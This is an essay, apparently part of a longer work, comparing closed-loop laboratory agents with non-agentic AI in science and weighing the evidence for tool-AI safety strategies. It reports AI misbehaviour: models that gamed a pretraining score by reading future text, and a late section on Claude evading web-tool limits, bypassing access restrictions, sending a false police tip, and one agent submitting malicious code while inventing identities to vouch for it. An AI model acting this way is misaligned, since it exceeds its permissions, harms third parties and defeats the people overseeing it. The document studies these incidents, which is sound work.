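Google has begun to connect Co-Scientist to such machines. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Schmidgall and colleagues linked it to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin films from gases. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of materials only a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled MXenes in important ways, though this does not prove that it was one.

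## Systems that run their own experiments

The reactor that Google connected to Co-Scientist was only partly automated. A closed-loop system proposes an experiment, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one. Engineers built such systems long before language models could write a protocol, and the best-known early one ran experiments on yeast.

### Adam and Eve

Yeast carries out some chemical reactions for which biologists know the enzyme but not the gene that encodes it. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built a robot called Adam to identify the missing genes. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe its cycle:

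1. Adam finds a reaction in its computer model of yeast metabolism whose enzyme has no known gene.
2. It looks up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, then searches the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match is a hypothesis.
3. It uses the model to work out which nutrients should change the growth of yeast that lacks the suspected gene.
4. Robot arms and liquid handlers grow that strain and ordinary yeast, with and without the nutrients. Over about four days, plate readers measure how cloudy each culture becomes, which indicates growth.
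5. A statistical program decides whether the strains differ as predicted, and the result goes into the model.

The second step needs no lab work and closely resembles Swanson's ABC model. A database links a reaction to a gene in another organism, and a sequence comparison links that gene to one in yeast. Unlike Arrowsmith, Adam could then test the hypothesis, starting up to 1,000 small experiments a day.

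In results published in 2009, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The researchers verified three of the 12 by hand. A closer search of the literature turned up evidence for six more, which makes Adam's answers more credible but less new, since a very thorough reader might have found those six without a robot.

Adam also reached at least one wrong conclusion, that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. Tests with 11 nutrients seemed to support this. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model left out this kind of regulation, so the robot could not generate that explanation. More experiments of the same kind would probably have increased Adam's confidence in its answer. Some evidence suggests that the gene does both jobs, in which case Adam's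 answer was right but its reasoning was incomplete.

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs. It used statistics and machine learning to choose which compounds in a library to test, instead of testing them all. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026), Eve identified an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria.

### One full cycle at Chalmers

Eve is now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where King's group has combined it with a language model. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which the university announced in September in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). The language model is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the system's reasoning is well behind what current models could offer.

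The experiments on formic acid, which is toxic to yeast, went through the whole cycle:

1. **Hypothesis.** A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. It then linked these to amino acid levels in 4,678 strains that each lacked one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that more glutamate in the cell makes yeast less resistant to formic acid.
2. **Protocol.** GPT-4o wrote several versions of an experiment, and a second copy of the model chose the best. A person checked the plan for safety. A third copy turned it into a file that the laboratory machines could follow. The plan included alanine, another amino acid, as a control that should make no difference.
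3. **Robot.** A liquid handler filled the plates, and Eve grew the yeast for 20 hours. Other machines then collected the cells and extracted their contents.
4. **Measurement.** Eve recorded growth, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells. Glutamate turned out to protect the yeast slightly, the opposite of the prediction.
5. **Revised hypothesis.** Another program looked for chemicals whose levels went with better growth under formic acid. The highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock was aminoadipate. The system predicted that adding it would help, and ran a new experiment.

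Aminoadipate did ease the stress, by about 7% of growth for each millimolar added. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this before, but they caution that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic on their own. If formic acid has already stopped most of the growth, aminoadipate has less left to stop, so the combination can look better than expected even if aminoadipate gives no protection.

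The largest effect in the first experiment came from the control, alanine. At ten millimolar, it increased growth under formic acid by 486% relative to what the separate effects would predict, almost cancelling the acid's harm. A biologist might well have dropped glutamate and studied alanine, but the system did not make that switch in any of its nine hypotheses.

| Substance added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect | Specific, compared with the control? |
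|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
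| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | Unclear | No |

Three of the nine hypotheses correctly predicted a specific effect on growth. Six experiments had a clear effect, and the system predicted the direction correctly in three of them, which is what we'd expect from tossing a coin. The sample is too small to show that the predictions were worthless, but it suggests that the system was better at finding pairs of substances that interact than at predicting how they would interact.

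Each hypothesis also assumed that adding a substance would raise its level inside the cell. Only the arginine and caffeine result supported both the mechanism and the effect on growth. Each millimolar of arginine cut growth under caffeine by a further 19%, which compounds to about 65% at five millimolar. The same dose of alanine, the control, cut it by 32%. So "specific" here means that arginine had a larger effect than alanine, and much of the harm may come from amino acids in general.

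The system needed only existing data to test the ninth hypothesis. Proline had served as a control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the system looked up those measurements and found no sign of the predicted effect. The database keeps failed hypotheses along with successful ones, a record that published literature mostly lacks.

People still prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, and carried files between computers that had no network connection. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that people contributed no intellectual input beyond setting the system's scope and limits. But that exception includes a lot of the intellectual work, since the researchers had already chosen the organism, the kinds of hypothesis the system could form, and the statistics used to evaluate them. When the researchers tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, GPT-4o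 sometimes confused the direction of an effect.

### Research that runs as software

A yeast experiment takes about a day, and most experiments on animals or patients take far longer. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts these slow, only partly informative tests with the quick, cheap checks available in mathematics and program search. Research on language models falls between the two, because its experiments need expensive chips but software can run the whole cycle.

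After finding that AI ideas lost their lead when people carried them out, the Stanford group built a system to carry out ideas automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed changes to two existing programs. One pretrains a small language model to predict text. The other post-trains a larger model on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

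A model writes up to ten versions of the code for each idea in parallel and revises any that do not fit the existing program. The system takes the first version that fits, finds free chips, runs the experiment and returns the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas, 90% of them ran successfully on pretraining and 84% on post-training. When GPT-5 coded Sonnet's ideas, the rates fell to 78% and 42%. A failed run is therefore weak evidence against an idea, because another model might have written code that worked.

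Si and colleagues then compared two ways of learning from the scores. The first was evolutionary search, which worked as follows:

1. The model proposes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, and the system runs them.
2. The next prompt asks for two kinds of idea. Some should combine the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the original program, and others should be completely different from what the model has tried.
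3. The system runs the new batch and repeats the process, asking for more combinations and fewer new directions as the search goes on.

| Task | Original program | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining: time to reach a target score | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from students on a Stanford course for the first task and a public speed competition for the second. The search roughly matched the best student, since the gap of 0.6 percentage points could easily be noise. On pretraining, it nearly halved the time but was still more than nine times slower than the experts, who had been improving one another's solutions.

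The feedback helped GPT-5, whose search beat generating the same number of ideas without feedback and keeping the best. But Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving. By the second round after its opening batch, Sonnet had found that a simplified training objective worked better and had tuned its settings to reach 69.4%. It built on this in every later round but never beat that score.

A search made up increasingly of variations on past successes will tend to settle around the first big one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving under the same procedure. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of ideas each model proposed. About 41% of Sonnet's post-training ideas only adjusted existing settings, compared with 4% of Opus's, and such adjustments soon run out. But Sonnet still did better on that task with its narrow approach, while Opus reached only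 61.6%.

### Why the average rose but the best result did not

The second method was reinforcement learning. The team used the scores to retrain the model, a fairly small one called Qwen3-30B, instead of showing it its past results. On the post-training task, the average score of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best score in each batch fluctuated without clearly improving.

Even the higher average is well below the original program's 48%, because the team gave failed runs a score of zero. An idea that changes almost nothing can therefore score far above average, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores above average. Evolutionary search was stricter because it built only on ideas that beat the original program.

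On the pretraining task, the model increasingly proposed two easy changes. One replaced the component that keeps the network's internal values on a steady scale with a similar one. The other averaged several saved versions of the network. Together, these made up 51 of 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 near the end. The model also came to write less reasoning before each idea. Si and colleagues think this is because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which failed to run more often.

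To estimate the loss, suppose that one in 100 of the other ideas would be a breakthrough. The first batch contained 77 of these ideas, so its chance of including at least one breakthrough was 1 − 0.99⁷⁷, or about 54%. The later batch contained nine, so its chance was 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. Meanwhile, the average improves because fewer runs fail, but that doesn't make up for the loss if a laboratory is looking for one excellent idea.

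Reinforcement learning does not always cause this collapse. In the later study by Lin and colleagues, it produced a model that took bigger risks. One possible reason is that the training rewarded the improvement GPT-6 Sol predicted, so a programming error did not automatically give a complicated idea a score of zero.

Neither study shows that the winning ideas would work in much larger models, where a small gain would be worth far more. Si and colleagues did not test this. Several of their models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models could not search the literature. This suggests the ideas were sensible, though other groups had usually published them first.

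### Agents that analyse old data

An agent can also get feedback by testing its hypotheses on data other people have collected, instead of running a new experiment. OpenScientist, which Roberts, Abrams and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, is an open-source example. A scientist gives it a question, and it searches the literature, forms hypotheses, writes and runs analyses, and reports its findings. It can also run on a computer with no outside connection, which suits confidential patient records.

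Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes five case studies that experts evaluated. In one, OpenScientist built a model that used blood proteins to predict how long people would survive, and the predictions held up in a group whose data the system had not seen. In another, its hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, held up in a separate set of patients. It also agreed with an independent human analysis of protein data in a blind comparison that the researchers had planned in advance.

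These are better tests than asking readers whether an idea sounds good, because the data could have contradicted the hypotheses. The hidden group is particularly valuable because a program that tries 100 useless hypotheses on one dataset will find about five that pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and most of those will fail when tested on new people. The developers' estimate that the system does months of work in minutes is less well supported, since none of the case studies compared what researchers found with and without it.

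Existing data can answer only the questions that its measurements cover. OpenScientist proposed that tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, is linked to a change in the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. To find out whether one causes the other, a laboratory would have to alter the tau in living cells and measure the acidity. Further analysis cannot replace that experiment, though it may show whether the experiment is worth doing.

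Testing a result on new participants protects against chance findings, but it does not remove a bias that the new group shares with the original one. In the estrogen case, if healthier women were more likely to choose hormones, a hidden group from the same population would have shown the same misleading link between estrogen and less Alzheimer's. It took a randomised trial to cast doubt on that link.

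Technology Networks reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype of Biomni, another biomedical research agent. This popularity is good evidence that scientists find it convenient, but it can't replace such tests.

### The A-Lab dispute

In 2023, an automated laboratory in California called A-Lab appeared to show that robots could discover new materials. A-Lab mixes and heats powders to make compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. It then fires X-rays at the product and compares the resulting pattern with the one the target should produce. If the product is wrong, it can try another recipe.

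Chemistry World describes the original claim that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted over 17 days, running about 21 experiments a day. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to serious problems in the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then worked on a fuller critique.

Much of the dispute concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share positions at random. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, but the ordered one has extra lines, which may be faint. If software compares the pattern only with the ordered version, it can report a new compound when the robot has made a disordered one that chemists already know.

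*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critique concluded none of A-Lab's compounds were new. About two thirds were more likely known, disordered versions of the targets, and most of the rest had already appeared in the literature.

The A-Lab team later corrected its paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), changing "novel" in the title to "inorganic". In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive, which left 36 successes from 57 targets.

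Both sides' counts can be right because the correction counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while the critique treats it as a different material. Xu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports A-Lab's ability to run an automated campaign and use X-ray results to guide it. That is a real engineering achievement, but it is not a discovery when the compound was already known.

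Whether the compounds were new depended on what other chemists had published, which X-ray measurements could not show. Di Gianluca and colleagues found this hard to check when they tried to make 34 predicted compounds. They had screened out known materials mainly with the databases, but a later literature search showed that three of the compounds they made were already known, and that a 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth without giving its structure. One of the known compounds was in a major crystal database, but another database still labelled it "theoretical". An automated laboratory for finding new materials therefore also needs a good way to search and read the literature.

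Their results also show that success depends heavily on the choice of targets. Only three of the 34 were new compounds in a predicted ordered structure, and ten formed disordered versions instead. An earlier group tried to make 16 compounds from one family that chemists understand well, and 15 formed as predicted. Some failures were predictable. A model that uses only the chemical formula estimated the chance of disorder at 20% or less for the three new compounds, but at 90% for one that turned out disordered.

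### When feedback misleads

Experimental results correct confident mistakes that a reader could not detect. Without the yeast experiment, nothing would have corrected the Chalmers system's claim that glutamate makes yeast more vulnerable to formic acid. But a system that chooses its next step by a score will also exploit any errors in that score.

The mildest problem is that the top score may be partly luck. Suppose half of the variation among measured scores reflects real differences between ideas and half is noise. If both follow normal distributions, the best of 500 measured scores will be about three standard deviations above average, but only half of that advantage will be real. Running the winner again would reveal the part due to luck. Si and colleagues reran their best pretraining recipe under the conditions of the speed competition, which makes its improvement more believable.

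Repeating an experiment doesn't help when an idea exploits a flaw in the test, because the flaw inflates the score every time. In pretraining, the score measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. While developing their system, Si and colleagues repeatedly encountered ideas that changed the part of the model that uses earlier text so that it could also use later text. A model with access to the answer gets an excellent score without learning anything. The researchers responded by making the final test reveal the text one piece at a time. For post-training, they kept the scoring code where the system could not change it.

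The Chalmers system has fewer opportunities of this kind, because its language model only designs the experiment, and separate programs measure and analyse the growth. But a laboratory can reach a wrong conclusion even when nothing games its score. Adam's 11 nutrient tests agreed with one another because the overlooked kinase could explain them all. A-Lab could have repeated an X-ray scan many times and still confused an ordered crystal with a disordered one.

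These systems needed a different kind of check, and in each case people supplied it. The Stanford researchers found the leak and changed the test. Biologists knew about the kinase. Outside chemists questioned A-Lab's crystals by reanalysing its existing measurements and reading what others had already published.

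## How the yields of reading and testing compare

Reading had a higher raw hit rate than testing, but mostly because it was judged by a looser standard. IBM Watson, which only compared abstracts, made correct predictions for five of the seven new ALS proteins that Bakkar and colleagues checked (71%). The yeast system at Chalmers, which ran its own experiments, produced nine hypotheses, of which three were right (33%). A protein counted as a hit if it changed in either direction, whereas a yeast hypothesis had to predict the direction and have a larger effect than a control. Six of the nine yeast experiments had a clear effect of some kind, so the looser standard would raise the Chalmers rate to 67%.

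Other comparisons between published systems have the same problem. The systems also work in different fields, use models released years apart, and get different kinds of help from people. Laboratories are also less likely to publish failures than successes. If the true hit rate is 10%, and laboratories publish every success but only a quarter of their failures, the published rate will be about 31%.

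A weak baseline can have a similar effect. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a researcher describes comparing AI methods with the best conventional numerical methods on equal terms and finding that any advantage the AI had usually disappeared.

### A fair experiment

A fair experiment would use the same model, question and budget, and vary only the model's ability to run tests. Suppose the budget covers 100 tests at $10,000 each. Three versions of the system could spend it as follows.

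| Version | How it uses the 100 tests |
|---|---|
| Reader | Submits 100 hypotheses at once and never sees a result |
| Adviser | Submits 20 hypotheses, learns the results from the people who test them, and uses these to choose the next 20, for five rounds |
| Agent | Controls the laboratory, and can also redesign a test, repeat it or stop early |

The difference between Reader and Adviser would measure the value of feedback, and the difference between Adviser and Agent would measure the value of agency. Most published comparisons do not separate these two effects.

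A separate laboratory would need to retest the hypotheses that passed, without knowing which version proposed them. It should also test some plausible hypotheses picked at random, to show how often a guess would pass. The organisers would have to publish the full list of hypotheses in advance, so that no failures could be left out of the results.

The main obstacle is probably cost. If Reader had a hit rate of 2% and Adviser had 4%, a study would need about 1,140 tests of each version, at more than $11 million per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In research on language models, where Lin and colleagues' experiments cost about $200 each, the same study would cost around $230,000 per version. That cheaper study would be well worth doing, though its result might not hold for biology.

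The Stanford group came close to comparing Reader with Adviser in its automated search. GPT-5 found better training methods when it saw its earlier scores than when it generated the same number of ideas without them. The result covers only one model and one kind of problem, but the comparison is cleaner than any between two published systems.

### Answering questions and running projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison, the SDE evaluation, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They tested ten language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on 1,125 questions about 43 common research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They also set up eight projects that needed many of the same skills. In each project, a model proposed candidates, a simulator or other program scored them, and a fixed rule kept the promising ones before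 the model proposed more.

In one project, models searched 1.37 million transition metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom) for the one with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field can shift a molecule's electrons. No model did well on questions about such complexes, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best one within 100 suggestions. 100 random picks would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

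The opposite happened in retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards to simpler ingredients. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions correctly, but in the project the models often produced invalid routes, and they did not beat older specialised programs. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, did best. One likely reason is that errors accumulate along a route. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will get a six-step route right only 38% of the time.

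Song and colleagues conclude that a model's scores on questions only partly predict how well it will do on a project. Feedback seems to make up for gaps in the model's knowledge when a program can score every guess and a slightly better guess gets a slightly better score. It seems to help less when one bad step ruins the whole answer.

The SDE evaluation does not show how much the feedback helped, because every project included it. Measuring that would have required giving the same models the same projects with the scores hidden. The results also rest on simulations, and a complex that scores well in a simulation may perform poorly in a laboratory. But the set-up does separate feedback from agency fairly well. Software ran the simulations and a fixed rule chose what to keep, so the models found the best metal complex while acting as advisers, with little more freedom than when they answered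 questions.

### What a supported finding costs

A simple model shows what a better reader would be worth:

cost per supported finding = (cost of an idea + cost of a test) / hit rate

Suppose an idea costs $1, a test costs $10,000 and 2% of tests succeed. A laboratory will run an average of 50 tests for each success.

| Change | Cost per supported finding |
|---|---|
| None | $500,050 |
| Ideas become free | $500,000 |
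| Tests cost half as much | $250,050 |
| The hit rate doubles to 4% | $250,025 |

If an idea costs $1, a test costs $10,000 and 2% of tests succeed, each success costs about $500,000, and making ideas free saves only $50 of that. A language model's ability to write thousands of hypotheses overnight therefore matters little unless the laboratory can use the extra ideas to raise its hit rate, for example by testing only the most promising ones. The laboratory could spend $1,000 on 1,000 ideas for every test and still come out ahead if this raised its hit rate from 2% to above 2.2%.

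Feedback also increases the number of findings by raising the hit rate. Suppose Adviser starts at 2% and learns enough from each round of 20 tests to gain one percentage point, so that it reaches 6% in the fifth round. It averages 4% and gets four findings from 100 tests, where Reader gets two. A reader good enough to start at 4% would do just as well without any feedback. In this model, running tests to learn from them and reading better both raise the average hit rate, and which takes fewer resources will vary from field to field.

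A faster laboratory doesn't necessarily make findings cheaper. If it runs twice as many tests a year at the same price per test, it makes twice as many findings but spends twice as much. A better reader gets more findings from the same tests, so it is worth more than a faster laboratory when money is short or when tests use up something scarce, such as patients with a rare disease. It is also worth more when the test can't be sped up, as in a trial that has to follow patients for three years.

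A better reader helps less when the hit rate is already high. Among the protein designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound their targets, so even perfect predictions could only about halve the number of tests needed per success. If the hit rate were 2%, they could reduce that number fiftyfold. A faster laboratory is also the better investment when tests are cheap and little has been published on the question.

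The formula leaves out the value of each finding, so it is a fair way to compare two systems only if their findings are about equally valuable.

### Cheap and expensive checks

The cost of a test varies enormously between fields. Zitnik argues that AI methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved mathematical bounds that had stood for decades because a computer can check each candidate at almost no cost, often as soon as the AI generates it. If generating an idea and checking it cost one cent each, and one idea in a million works, a success costs $20,000 on average. If each check were instead a $10,000 experiment, a success would cost about $10 billion.

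A hit rate that is far too low for medicine can be good enough in mathematics when checking a result takes almost no effort. Making the checks even easier then saves almost nothing, and most of the effort goes into thinking of the result.

Feedback from biomedical tests is also sparse, late and noisy, as Zitnik points out. Suppose that 2% of a laboratory's hypotheses are true, and that its test passes every true one but also, by chance, 5% of the false ones. Out of 100 hypotheses, about two true and five false ones will pass. Repeating the test on those seven would cost $70,000, compared with $1 million for the first round, and would remove nearly all the false ones. But repetition removes only chance errors, so it would not have exposed Adam's mistake about the kinase.

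Zitnik thinks the evidence for closed loops in biomedicine is still often anecdotal, and proposes a division of labour close to the Adviser version. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI would review hypotheses as results came in and keep a record linking each result, including failures, to the hypothesis behind it.

### A backlog of hypotheses

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but does little to speed up tests, untested hypotheses should pile up and testing should become the bottleneck in research. A longer backlog can help by giving the laboratory more ideas to choose from, but the benefit of adding ideas soon shrinks. With predictions as good as Claude Opus 5.5's in the machine learning study, and under the same assumptions as the √R² rule, the top-ranked idea in a list of 1,000 would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, compared with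 1.75 in a list of 100. Ten times as many ideas would therefore increase the top idea's advantage by only about 30%. If the predictions were no better than chance, the extra 900 ideas would not improve the laboratory's choice at all.

### AlphaFold

Literature-based discovery is only one kind of non-agentic AI, and probably not the most successful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part. It has no goals beyond the prediction and takes no actions, so it is as clearly non-agentic as Arrowsmith, and it has been far more useful.

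AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from experimental data rather than from scientific articles. Its second version, from 2020, trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Laboratories had worked out most of these structures by firing X-rays at protein crystals. AlphaFold also learned from the sequences of related proteins, which are useful because two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded protein.

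These data avoid several of the problems of reading papers. A structure in the archive is a set of coordinates in a standard format, so a program does not have to interpret sentences such as "neither drug lowered viscosity". A long-running competition also provided a fair test, because its organisers give entrants sequences whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's predictions for many of these structures were about as accurate as experiments.

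The archive's American managers have put the cost of replacing a structure at roughly $100,000, so AlphaFold's training set would cost about $17 billion to replace. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which brings the cost of the training data to about $85 per prediction. AlphaFold reused the results of tests that taxpayers had mostly already paid for, rather than making testing unnecessary.

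A large number of predictions is not enough, either. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, also found with a predictive model. Understanding AI recounts that materials scientists who examined them called them "mostly junk", and that critics suggested the paper reported no new materials. The crystal predictions may have fared worse than AlphaFold's partly because AlphaFold learned from measured structures, while the crystal model learned mainly from calculated energies. The standard calculations assume an ordered crystal, but A-Lab's critics found that many real crystals are disordered.

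AlphaFold is strong evidence that a system without agency can transform a field, but it provides only limited evidence that such a system could do so by reading papers. It succeeded on a narrow question whose answers had a standard form, after thousands of laboratories had spent decades making the measurements.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics complicates the contrast between reading and testing because it needs no laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November and traces it to a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

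Much of the proof combines existing mathematics. The Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His argument uses multiplicity, a measure of how completely a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. 听雨 (2026) recounts in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* that Alpöge and Claude looked for one by applying another mathematical operation repeatedly so that its effects built up. Claude proposed repeating it about √X times for a sum of length X. Alpöge considered this one of Claude's most startling contributions.

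Swanson would have recognised the pattern, in which a method from one area supplies what another lacks, but the scale is very different. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Very few people could have read all of it, and Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

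But this work involved more than reading. 听雨, drawing on a profile in *Scientific American*, reports that Alpöge usually sends groups of Claude agents in a direction he has chosen, shows any progress to a few outside experts, and continues on the basis of their comments. He also has another language model translate the output into mathematics that his colleagues can follow. He probably worked this way on the Riemann hypothesis, in which case the search used agents, expert guidance and human feedback. He has not published a full record of it, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) adds that he hasn't disclosed how much computing power he used.

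The proof checker's role is clearer, at least at the end. Alpöge released the proof without a readable paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Experts could not make sense of his short note about the ideas. One of them told *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

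The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code within about a day. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false argument. No experiment in biology comes close to that certainty, let alone in a day.

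It is not public whether Lean also guided the search for the main ideas. It must have guided the writing of the code, because no human or machine writes 17 million lines that compile without first getting many of them wrong. Claude almost certainly wrote the code in a closed loop, repairing the steps that Lean rejected.

Understanding the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is taking longer than checking it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking all 175,187 of the proof's files on university computers without finding an error. He is also writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models, but its 265-page second draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

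Two other results suggest what less guidance can achieve. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, a few months earlier, an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but by building on decades of earlier research it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant points lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt, which *Quanta* contrasted with Alpöge's months of guided work.

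Neither case is a clean test of reading without agency. One prompt can start a long run in which a model writes programs, checks its work and tries again, so the number of prompts measures only how much people helped. The failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is not a good control for the successful one, because the model, the computing power and the available mathematics may all have changed between them.

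Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most of biology and medicine doesn't meet that condition. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can combine a vast literature into something new when a computer can check every step, but much weaker evidence that AI could find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease by reading about it.

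It also doesn't show how much agency the work needed. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a file, so it needs no access to the outside world. A person or a short fixed program could pass a non-agentic model's attempts to Lean and return the errors, much as the SDE projects passed suggestions to a simulator. Nobody knows whether that arrangement would have found this proof, or how much longer it would have taken.

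## What the evidence implies for safety strategies

The argument for favouring non-agentic AI has three premises:

1. Agency is a main source of the risk that people lose control of AI.
2. Much of AI's scientific benefit is available without agency.
3. The remaining benefit is worth giving up.

We can use the scientific record to test only the claim about non-agentic AI's scientific benefits. The danger from agents depends on how they behave when people give them access to the world, and whether forgoing them is worth the loss depends partly on what rival companies would do.

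### Tool AI and oracle AI

The idea of building advanced AI as a tool is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested it in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. A tool AI would calculate which action scores best on some measure and explain the alternatives, while an agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action.

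In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University analysed oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A superintelligent oracle with goals of its own could choose answers that manipulate the people who read them.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied to such proposals in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent, so its owners will be under commercial pressure to let it act. He also argued that a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments should learn faster than one that takes whatever people give it, so agents should end up more intelligent as well as more useful.

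The evidence only partly supports his argument about learning. GPT-5 found better training methods when it saw its earlier results, but a fixed program passed those results back, so the model needed feedback more than autonomy. Robin was in fact more reliable as a fixed sequence of steps than as an agent. The commercial argument has held up better. By 2025, the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents, as Bengio and colleagues noted in their original Scientist AI proposal.

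### Evidence from recent incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

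Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. The vague task and a working form are enough to explain this without a hidden goal. A system that could only describe what it would type would have done no harm. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, which limited what Claude could do without changing its goals.

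Cybersecurity tests produced more serious cases. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount that one agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented online identities to vouch for the code. The agent kept pressing the maintainer to accept it even after the harmful part had been discovered.

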